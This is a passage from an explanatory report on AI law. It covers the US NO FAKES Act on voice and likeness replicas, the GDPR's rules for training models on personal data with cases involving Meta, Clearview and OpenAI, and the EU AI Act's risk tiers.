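- It contains "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses" of the replica.
- It lasts no more than ten years.

A licence for a child can last at most five years, ends when the child turns 18 and needs a court's approval. These terms do not apply where a collective bargaining agreement, such as an actors' union contract, already covers digital replicas.

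One of the two activities that create liability is making an unauthorized replica available to the public. Producing a replica in private is not enough, although a user who keeps one on his own computer may still break a state law.

The other is supplying a tool for making unauthorized replicas. Under the bill, a product fails if it meets any one of three tests: its maker "primarily designed" it to produce replicas of one or more specifically identified individuals without authorization, it has only limited commercial use apart from that, or someone markets it for that purpose. The marketing test covers advertising by the supplier or by a partner who acts in concert with the supplier and with the supplier's knowledge. If the allegation about Suno's paid marketers were true and the bill were in force, the marketing test would be the main risk for Suno.

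Under the safe harbour in section (d)(1)(A) of the bill, a company whose product passes all three tests is not liable, directly or indirectly, for the replicas that its users publish.

The bill also holds a company that is not an online service liable only if it knows that a replica or tool is unauthorized, or deliberately avoids finding out. The company is not liable if it then removes or disables access as soon as it feasibly can. A separate provision protects a publisher whose synthetic voice happens to match a real person's, provided that the person is not publicly known or that her voice has no commercial value. It does not cover an accidental match with a famous singer's voice, so a company that discovers one has to act on it.

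Some uses need no permission at all. The exclusions cover:

- genuine news, public affairs and sports reporting to which the replica is relevant;
- documentary, historical or biographical portrayals, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part;
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, where the use is consistent with the public interest;
- uses that are "fleeting or negligible".

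None of these exclusions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct. A label that reads "made with AI" is no defence either.

### Notices and damages

Most people whose likeness appears in a fake would have to go to the website that hosts it, not the developer of the model. The bill sets up a system like the one for copyright complaints. The right holder sends a signed notice that identifies her, the material and where to find it, and states in good faith that the use is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies. The service must then remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. A site that mainly hosts users' uploads must also remove later uploads that match the material's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a specific file, but it has no general duty to monitor what people post.

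The uploader can send a counter-notice, which needs a notarized physical signature, a statement under penalty of perjury, and consent to being sued in federal court. The service may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the right holder has sued by then.

A successful claimant receives either a fixed sum or her actual losses plus the infringer's attributable profits, whichever is greater.

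| Who is liable | For publishing a replica | For supplying a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |

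A careless online service would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to a limit of $750,000. It would reach that limit after 150 displays or copies, which a popular song would pass within minutes. Courts could also order the infringer to stop, and could add punitive damages if it acted wilfully.

The bill would leave in place state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025. These include the ELVIS Act, New York's statute and the rule in *Midler*, so a developer that complied with the federal law would still have to check state law.

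### An app sold to clone one singer

An app that lets fans write a song and hear it in one named singer's voice would fail the "primarily designed" test, because its purpose is to make replicas of a specifically identified person. It would also fail the marketing test if its developer advertised it under her name without her agreement.

Under the bill, the company would first have to find out who can grant the right. The singer may already have given someone else an exclusive licence, and if she has an exclusive recording contract, her record company could also sue over replicas. The singer herself, not her manager, would then have to sign a document that describes the app. Describing the use as "personalised songs for subscribers, for private listening" is probably specific enough, but "any use in any medium" probably isn't.

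The licence would run for at most ten years. After it expired, fans could keep using songs made under it, within its terms, but the company would need a new agreement to make more. It would therefore have to record what she agreed to and when, and be able to switch off her voice on a given date.

If she refuses, the company cannot lawfully sell any version of this app, even with a disclaimer or a filter that catches 99% of offensive lyrics.

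Suppose the company goes ahead anyway and makes a profit of $300,000. The fixed sum for one product is $25,000, so the singer would claim the profit instead, along with any losses of her own. If the company had also released ten demonstration songs in her voice, those would add at least $250,000. She could ask a court to stop the sales. She could also send a notice to an app store registered for the bill's complaints system, and the store would lose its own protection if it kept the app on sale.

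If someone forges the singer's signature on a convincing licence, the company does not know that the app is unauthorized and is not yet liable. Once the singer complains, the company does know, and it has to withdraw her voice as soon as it feasibly can. A careful developer that does so would pay nothing under the bill, but the singer would have no federal claim against it for what happened before she complained.

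### A general voice model and the same singer

Suppose a different company offers a general voice model, which businesses use for audiobooks, translation and telephone menus. A user uploads half a minute of the singer's recordings, makes a song in her voice and posts it on a video site. The song may be identical to one from the app.

The user needed the singer's permission and would owe $5,000 for the song, or more if he profited from it. The video site would have to remove the song after a notice and block exact copies. The company that made the model would owe nothing, because its product has plenty of other uses and the company did not build or advertise it around identified people. The bill would not require the company to ask the singer, check whether users have consent or install a filter.

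This safe harbour does not depend on what the developer knows. If the singer sent the company proof that one customer had cloned her voice 40 times, the bill would still not require it to close his account. The voice service described at the beginning, whose filter cut impersonations from 5,000 a month to 500, would owe nothing under the bill with or without the filter. Federal liability alone would therefore give a developer no reason to pay for such a filter.

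A general developer could lose this protection by its own conduct:

- It could advertise its model with the singer's name, or knowingly work with a marketer who does so.
- It could release a separate product built around her voice.
- It could publish users' clips in a public gallery. The safe harbour protects it for offering the tool, not for distributing the clips, so it would need a way to receive complaints and act on them.

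The bill is harder to apply to conduct like that alleged against Lovo. A service might offer 500 ready-made voices under invented names, each cloned from a real actor. The company would have chosen the actors and copied their voices, but because it hides who they are, it is unclear whether it would be dealing in replicas of "specifically identified" individuals. If a court decided it was not, the actors would have to rely on state law, as Lehrman and Sage did.

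State law also matters to the general developer because the federal safe harbour covers only claims under the federal Act. Suno's case may show how much responsibility a general service has for imitations that its users request. Until it does, a prudent developer would test its name filters, act on complaints and require users to confirm that they have the speaker's consent, although no current federal statute obliges it to take these steps for an ordinary cloned song. They would lower the developer's risk but would not amount to permission.

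### Intimate images and Denmark's proposal

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, already makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated replicas. Since May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

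The Act gives victims neither a right they can license nor a private claim for damages. It also places no duty on developers simply for building an image model, and it covers the model's output only when someone publishes it or threatens to. The EU, by contrast, has banned "nudifier" tools themselves. The Act's removal duty is usefully exact, since a platform can count the 48 hours and a victim can check whether the image is gone.

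In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a likeness right to its copyright law, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. People could object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. Performers would have a similar right over imitations of their performances. The proposal has exceptions, including for satire and parody. It is broader than *Midler* because it also covers people who aren't famous and imitations that aren't used to sell anything. But it concerns sharing, so it would require less of a developer that only supplies a tool than the NO FAKES Act would.

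### Opt-in and opt-out in Sora 2

A developer that decides to respect people's likenesses must also decide how to treat people who haven't responded. An opt-in rule allows it to use a person's likeness only after she agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it to use the likeness until she objects. If a developer invites 10,000 performers to opt out and 600 do, it treats the other 9,400 as available, including those who never received the message.

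When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it applied an opt-in rule to living people and an opt-out rule to copyrighted characters. Users could record their own face and voice and choose who could put them in videos, but OpenAI expected rights holders to object if they wanted to keep their characters out. Videos of famous characters spread immediately, and on 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that rights holders would get more control, closer to the opt-in rule for likenesses.

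The opt-in rule for living people did not always hold either. Users made videos with the actor Bryan Cranston's likeness and voice without his consent. On 20 October, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI said that it had strengthened its safeguards and that it supported the NO FAKES Act. For the dead, OpenAI kept an opt-out rule. It stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained, and it let representatives of other recently deceased people ask for the same.

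In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, but the agreement left out actors' faces and voices. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora.

Cranston's case shows why an opt-in policy does not ensure that a developer has permission. OpenAI had promised to ask first, but its system could generate likenesses of people it had not asked, so keeping the promise depended on filters that sometimes failed. The NO FAKES Act would not have made OpenAI liable merely for offering a general video model, but it might have made the company liable for videos it showed to the public in its own app, once it had received a notice or otherwise knew about them.

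### Free-speech objections

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, defends it as protection for ordinary people as well as artists. She said AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Cruz and several civil liberties groups object that the bill would also restrict lawful speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) considers it a threat to films, satire and commentary, which have long depicted real people without their permission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the 2025 version would push websites to install crude filters, suppress useful tools and expose anonymous users on a complainant's word.

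The objection about tools is now somewhat weaker. The reported bill does not cover a general model unless its maker markets it for unauthorized copies of identified people or the model has little other use. A developer could still worry about borderline cases, such as when most of its customers turn out to want celebrity voices, but it can at least learn from the three tests what to avoid.

The concern about removals is harder to answer. A website that takes a clip down after a notice owes nothing, while one that leaves it up may owe $25,000 or more, and most sites will not study each parody before deciding whether to remove it. Copyright complaints already lead to mistaken removals. The person who complains signs electronically and declares a good-faith belief, whereas the person who answers must visit a notary. Even then, the site need not restore the clip, and if it does, the clip will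 have been offline for at least two weeks, which may be too long for a joke about an election.

The bill includes safeguards. Someone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. A registered service that reasonably believed a clip was not a replica pays only actual damages. This limit on damages covers only mistakes about whether a clip is a replica, so it doesn't help a service that correctly recognises a replica but wrongly judges it to be satire.

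Fingerprint matching has a related weakness because it detects that two files are the same but not why someone posted them. If a critic uploads the same clip to explain that it is fake, the site's system will remove it along with the copies posted to deceive people, although the critic's use may fall within an exclusion.

The EFF's point about anonymity still applies to the reported text. A right holder can obtain a subpoena that orders a website to identify an uploader. She files a copy of her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement of purpose with a court clerk, who signs the subpoena if the papers are in order. No judge has to consider first whether the clip was lawful.

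The exclusions for satire and commentary may protect a speaker in court, but litigation is expensive. A comedian who puts a singer's cloned voice in a song mocking her might have to persuade a judge that the song is consistent with the public interest. If the singer wins, the court must order him to pay her lawyers' reasonable fees. He can recover his own fees only if he wins and the court finds that she did not sue in good faith.

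## Does data protection law require permission to use personal data in AI?

A woman whose old forum posts are among the billions of web pages a company collects to train a language model has much less say over their use than a singer, who can often settle the matter by refusing to license her voice. In the EU, the woman's position depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and protects personal data even if they are already public.

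The GDPR's main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which includes a developer that chooses web pages and trains a model on them. The law also applies to developers outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

### Six legal bases

Under Article 6, processing personal data is unlawful unless at least one of six legal bases applies:

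- the person has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with her;
- the developer has a legal obligation to do it;
- it is necessary to protect somebody's life;
- it is necessary for a public task;
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the developer or someone else, and the person's own interests and rights do not override them.

Developers need a legal basis for collecting, storing and deleting personal data as well as for training on it, because all of these count as processing. Suppose a developer downloads 1 billion web pages, of which 200 million contain personal data. A filter removes the personal data from 95% of those 200 million pages, so 10 million pages that still contain some go into training. The developer needs a legal basis for the personal data in all 200 million.

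Consent rarely works for a developer that collects web pages, because the developer usually has no contact details for the people mentioned on those pages and cannot treat silence as agreement. People can also withdraw consent at any time, and the developer would then have to stop using their data from that point on.

### The legitimate-interests test

Most AI developers therefore rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, says that no legal basis ranks above another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The developer must meet all three, and must assess them and record the result before processing the data.

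The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, so the possibility of finding a use for the data later would not qualify. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how this applies to AI because national regulators had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify.

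The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose as effectively. If a model trained without personal data would work as well, the developer may not use personal data. This seldom rules out scraping, but it limits what a developer may keep. A language model can probably do without private telephone numbers. The developer has a better case for keeping politicians' names in news reports, since the model could not otherwise answer questions about them.

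The developer then weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. There is no formula for this, but the EDPB tells regulators to consider how revealing the data are, how many people they concern, whether any are children, what harm could follow and how likely that harm is. The test about rights therefore includes a risk assessment.

People's reasonable expectations also matter. Someone who reviews a restaurant on an open website expects strangers to read the review, but may not expect a company to train a model on it. Mentioning the training in the company's privacy policy does not by itself show that the reviewer could reasonably expect it.

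If the balance seems to go against the developer, it can add safeguards and weigh again. For web scraping, the EDPB suggests measures such as:

- leaving out sites on especially sensitive subjects;
- respecting robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what automated collectors should not copy;
- replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones;
- waiting for a reasonable time between collection and training, so that people can object;
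- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins.

Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards, so a developer cannot strengthen its case just by securing its servers. The EDPB also does not say how many safeguards are enough, because regulators decide case by case. The developer writes its own justification for using the data and may learn only years later whether a regulator or court accepts it.

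### Meta in Cologne

A German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, applied the test to Meta in May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court to stop it. Heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the court rejected the application on 23 May.

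The organisation argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary or proportionate. Meta replied that it needed the posts to adapt its AI to regional customs and that no less intrusive data would do. According to a case summary from the publisher Facultas (2025), the court sided with Meta because training needs large quantities of data, which nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and because Meta's interest outweighed that of its users. It did so even though some of the data concerned minors and people who did not use Meta's services. Meta had removed some identifying details and let users object in advance.

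The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the reasoning important for any company that wants to train AI on its users' or customers' data. It is less helpful to a company that scrapes other people's websites, which usually cannot tell the people affected about the training or offer them a form for objections, as Meta can with its own users. The case was also urgent, so the court examined it only summarily and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta, did not forbid the training either, but told the company to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards worked.

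### Sensitive data

Article 9 is stricter about data that reveal a person's health, sex life, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and about biometric data used to identify someone. Nobody may process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. The two exceptions most relevant to a private developer cover processing with the person's explicit consent and processing of data that the person has "manifestly made public".

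A developer can argue that a woman made her epilepsy public if she wrote about it on a forum under her own name, but not if her sister wrote the post.

A web crawl will inevitably collect many posts like the sister's. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice ruled on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them. It held that the ban covers the whole set if any item is sensitive and no exception applies. Taken literally, this would make almost every large web crawl unlawful.

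The Cologne court avoided that result. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges held that people who post about themselves in a public account make the information public, because an average user must know that anyone can see it. For posts about other people, they held that the ban applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. The judges were not entirely sure of this second point, which turns a prohibition into an opt-out. The woman with epilepsy would have to discover her sister's post, guess that Meta was using it, and ask for its removal before the ban protected her.

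### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from public websites and social networks. It computed a set of measurements that distinguishes each face from others, and sold police forces a search engine based on these measurements. An officer who uploads a photograph receives other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared.

Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French regulator rejected the company's claim to a legitimate interest because the intrusion was severe and people who put a photograph online could not reasonably expect it to be used in a facial recognition system for the police. Article 9 was a separate obstacle because the facial measurements Clearview takes from photographs are biometric data. Someone who posts a photograph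 has not also published these measurements, which can identify her anywhere.

No safeguard could have saved Clearview's business, because its customers paid to identify people. A language model, by contrast, remains useful if its developer masks most private names. The fines total €90.5 million, but regulators have struggled to collect them. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it.

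### Where the GDPR turns to risk

Under the GDPR, every developer needs a legal basis to process personal data, however harmless the processing. Other duties increase with the risk. Article 24 requires suitable measures to comply with the law, Article 25 requires developers to build data protection into the design of their systems, and Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. For example, a company that stores a copy of much of the web needs stronger security than a club with 500 names on a mailing list. All three articles refer to risks "of varying likelihood and severity" for people's rights and freedoms, which is close to the definition of risk in the later AI Act.

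Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Large-scale processing of sensitive data always needs one, so a developer that trains a general model on web pages should expect to write one. The assessment has to:

- describe the processing and its purpose;
- assess whether it is necessary and proportionate;
- assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
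- set out measures to deal with those risks.

If the risk would still be high after those measures, the developer must consult its regulator before it starts, and the regulator can forbid the processing.

Companies often talk to regulators before launching an AI product. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which companies present their products at this stage and the regulator recommends design changes. Developers get advice on their particular product, which general guidelines cannot provide.

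The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data even when the risk is low, and its fines reflect the priority of this requirement. A developer that processes data without a legal basis, or ignores people's rights, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Articles 25, 32 and 35, the limits are €10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could therefore be fined up to €200 million for the first kind of breach and €100 million for the second.

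### What a person can demand from a web scraper

The woman in the forum has several claims against the developer, but she can use them only if she knows about the scraping. The GDPR normally requires a company that obtains people's data from elsewhere to inform them. If contacting them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the company can publish the information instead. The EDPB stresses that developers may use this exception only when they fully meet its conditions.

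A person can ask whether a developer holds data about them and request a copy. The developer normally has one month to answer. It can search its stored pages for the person's name, email address or forum username, but it may need their help to tell them apart from others with the same name.

She can also object to the processing on grounds relating to her own situation. The developer must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override her interests. A woman who fears that an employer will learn about her epilepsy has a stronger ground than someone who simply dislikes AI. The EDPB suggests that developers offer an unconditional opt-out instead, which would mean neither side has to argue its case.

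If her objection succeeds, or if the processing was unlawful from the start, she can demand erasure. She can also claim compensation if she proves that she suffered damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about data scraped from Facebook, that losing control of one's data can itself be damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. A Bavarian appeal court later considered €250 suitable for a loss of control through third-party tracking tools. Few people will sue alone for such sums, but if 100,000 people joined a collective action and received €100 each, the developer would owe €10 million.

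### Why erasure is hard once a model has learned

Deleting the woman's post from the stored dataset is easy, but removing its effect on the model is much harder. The model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in many small steps, and it contains no list of the posts it was trained on.

At each training step, software measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. A weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases and *η* sets the size of the step. The woman's post contributes to *g* in one or a few steps. Subtracting that contribution afterwards would not remove the post's influence, because every later step started from weights the post had already altered.

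Retraining the model from scratch without the post removes its effect, but training a large model can take weeks or months on thousands of chips. No developer will do that for each request. A developer could collect requests and leave the data out of its next model, but the current one would stay in use until then. Further training takes less computing and makes the model less likely to reproduce the information, although researchers have often managed to recover traces afterwards. A filter that blocks the woman's details in the model's answers takes the least work. It protects her from most users, but the information remains in the weights for anyone who has a copy of them.

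### When a model is anonymous

If a model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and there is nothing in it to erase. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The EDPB does not treat all models as anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights and people can sometimes extract it.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators judge this case by case, and they can expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees use. A successful test against known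 attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". Because it considers each person separately, its standard has the same problem as risk thresholds. A chance of extraction that looks insignificant for each person can still mean that several people out of 100 million will probably have their data extracted.

Some models cannot be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model adjusted with recordings of one person to mimic their voice. In the EU, the company that cloned the singer's voice without a licence would therefore also have to justify its use of the singer's personal data under the GDPR.

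### What follows from unlawful training

If a developer trained a model without a valid legal basis, regulators can fine it, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that was processed unlawfully. Where that is impossible, the EDPB says they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. They can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

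What happens to the later use of the model depends on who uses it and on what remains in it:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the unlawful training counts against the company when it relies on legitimate interests for that use.
- If another company deploys such a model, regulators ask whether it made suitable checks beforehand. It should at least have looked at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach.
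- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not make that use unlawful.

The treatment of anonymous models could reward a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. However, a regulator can still punish the original training, and a developer gains nothing by merely asserting that its model is anonymous. If its records do not allow the regulator to confirm the claim, that alone may breach the GDPR.

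### OpenAI in Italy

Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Identifying a legal basis is one of the GDPR's more precise duties, because a developer can check before training whether it has named one and written down its reasons.

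On 18 March 2026, a Rome court annulled the decision against OpenAI by the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, without ruling on whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across borders has one lead regulator, normally the one in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Italian investigation began, so Italy could act. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The court held that Italy should by then have handed the case to Ireland (PPC Land, 2026).

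The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the record as one fine and "zero survivors". The annulment of that fine does not show that OpenAI's training was lawful, and Ireland's regulator could still examine the training.

### How far it is a law of permission

The GDPR requires a developer to have authorization for every use of personal data, but the law itself can give that authorization. A developer that passes the legitimate interests test does not need the person's agreement and does not have to pay her, so this legal basis fits neither the property rule nor the liability rule described earlier. She can object, but often only after the developer has collected her data.

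The GDPR comes closer to requiring the person's permission for sensitive data, although the Cologne court's reading weakens this. Canadian law puts more weight on consent. In May 2026, regulators there found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many digital laws. The package's separate AI Act part is already in force. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes three proposed GDPR changes that matter to AI developers. A new Article 88c would confirm that they can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. An exception to Article 9 would allow residual sensitive data in training sets. Information would no longer count as personal data for an organisation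 that could not reasonably identify the person it relates to.

The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first cut the proposal back. An early compromise text dropped the new definition of personal data, a change that EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the governments also opposed Article 88c, which the EU's data protection authorities had supported in February provided lawmakers added safeguards, according to the news agency Agence Europe (2026). By June the AI provisions had largely moved into recitals, the explanatory and non-binding passages of an EU law, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained.

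The governments then reversed their position and restored the article on AI as Article 88bis in the agreed text that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the text keeps the existing definition of personal data. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate. The camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

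Supporters want legal certainty. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests for training, but lawyers have disputed whether the law allows this. In September, industry groups argued in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give businesses the certainty they need and that countries could interpret it differently.

The privacy group noyb calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), it would make the use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never customers of an AI company. The Council added references to the right to object and the general duty in Article 24, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. In *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, Kitson (2026) reports that 64% of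 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector oppose letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

Noyb may overstate the effect of Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen, the article refers back to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test, so a court could still find that a particular developer had failed the test. But judges will probably be slower to find against a developer if the law expressly allows AI training to rest on legitimate interests, and noyb's objection is strongest on this point.

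For developers that scrape the web, the exception for sensitive data may matter more than Article 88bis. The September draft still contained a version of that exception, limited to "incidental and residual" processing. With such an exception, a developer that had tried to filter out posts like the sister's but missed some would no longer depend on the Cologne court's uncertain reading of Article 9.

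## What do the EU AI Act's risk tiers require of a developer?

Unlike the GDPR, which covers even harmless uses of personal data, the AI Act imposes almost no requirements on most AI products and concentrates its requirements on a few. A developer therefore has to find out which tier its product belongs to before it can know what the Act requires.

### The tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. General-purpose models have separate rules.

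| Tier | Example | Main demand on the developer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | Do not sell or use it | 2 February 2025 (sexual images: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk, listed uses | Software that ranks job applicants | Full set of duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products | AI in a surgical robot | Full set of duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | Tell users, mark the output | 2 August 2026 |
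| Everything else | Spam filters | Help staff to understand AI | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation, plus safety duties for the largest | 2 August 2025 for new models |

Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI, including manipulating people into decisions likely to cause significant harm. It also bans tools that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, as Clearview did. Unlike the legitimate-interests test, this ban applies without any balancing of interests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current wording of the prohibitions.

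Other prohibitions have exceptions that a developer must interpret. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person, but they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts. They may also use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

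A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU safety law covers the product and an outside body must check it before sale. Article 6(2) covers a system whose use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services such as credit, and policing, but only the specific uses listed within each area count. The Commission can change the list only under conditions set in Article 7.

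Article 50 sets transparency duties. People who talk to a chatbot must be told that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. Developers of systems that generate text, sound or images must mark the output so software can recognise it as artificial, and deployers who publish deepfakes must disclose them. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and a voluntary code on marking is available. Developers whose generators were on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks.

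The only general duty left for a developer whose product falls outside these categories is in Article 4, which requires it to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, it had to ensure, as far as it could, that staff understood AI sufficiently. Other laws, including the GDPR, still apply to these products.

The categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and it must also tell them that it is a machine.

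### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, so its developer has separate obligations. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must do more. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in under 12 days.

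The developer must notify the Commission and can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers of models in this group must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply.

The presumption is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the number of training operations, even before training starts. But that number only roughly predicts what the model can do. A harmless model could exceed the threshold, and a model that gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon could fall below it.

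### How purpose decides the tier

An AI system's risk tier depends mainly on what its developer intends it to do. The Act takes this "intended purpose" from the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. For the uses in Annex III, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". The Commission issued the draft for consultation in May, after the 2 February deadline that Article 6 set for the guidelines.

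Similar software can therefore belong to different tiers. A system that assesses whether a person can repay a loan is high-risk, while one that assesses only companies is not. In recruitment, the tier can depend on who uses the tool. In the European Commission's worked examples, a program that ranks vacancies at a jobseeker's own request falls outside Annex III, but one that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk.

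A rule based on purpose lets a developer work out its duties before it has built or tested anything. But the tier is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular product is, because lawmakers judged the danger of each category as a whole when they wrote the list. A program that ranks 12 applicants a year for a bakery is high-risk, while one that recommends videos to 100 million people generally isn't.

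The developer also has some control over the classification, because it writes the instructions. Suppose an employer pastes job applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. If the chatbot's developer never presented it as a recruitment tool, the developer has probably not supplied a high-risk system, though its case is weaker if it advertised the chatbot for "every task in your business". Under Article 25, someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the developer's duties, so the employer might have to meet all the requirements described below.

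The 2026 amendments require the original developer to help in such a case, for example by supplying documentation, describing known failures and allowing tests. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore spare the developer much of this work and leave the new provider with much less information.

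### The Article 6(3) exemption

A developer can show that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk after all. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
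- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or performance at work.

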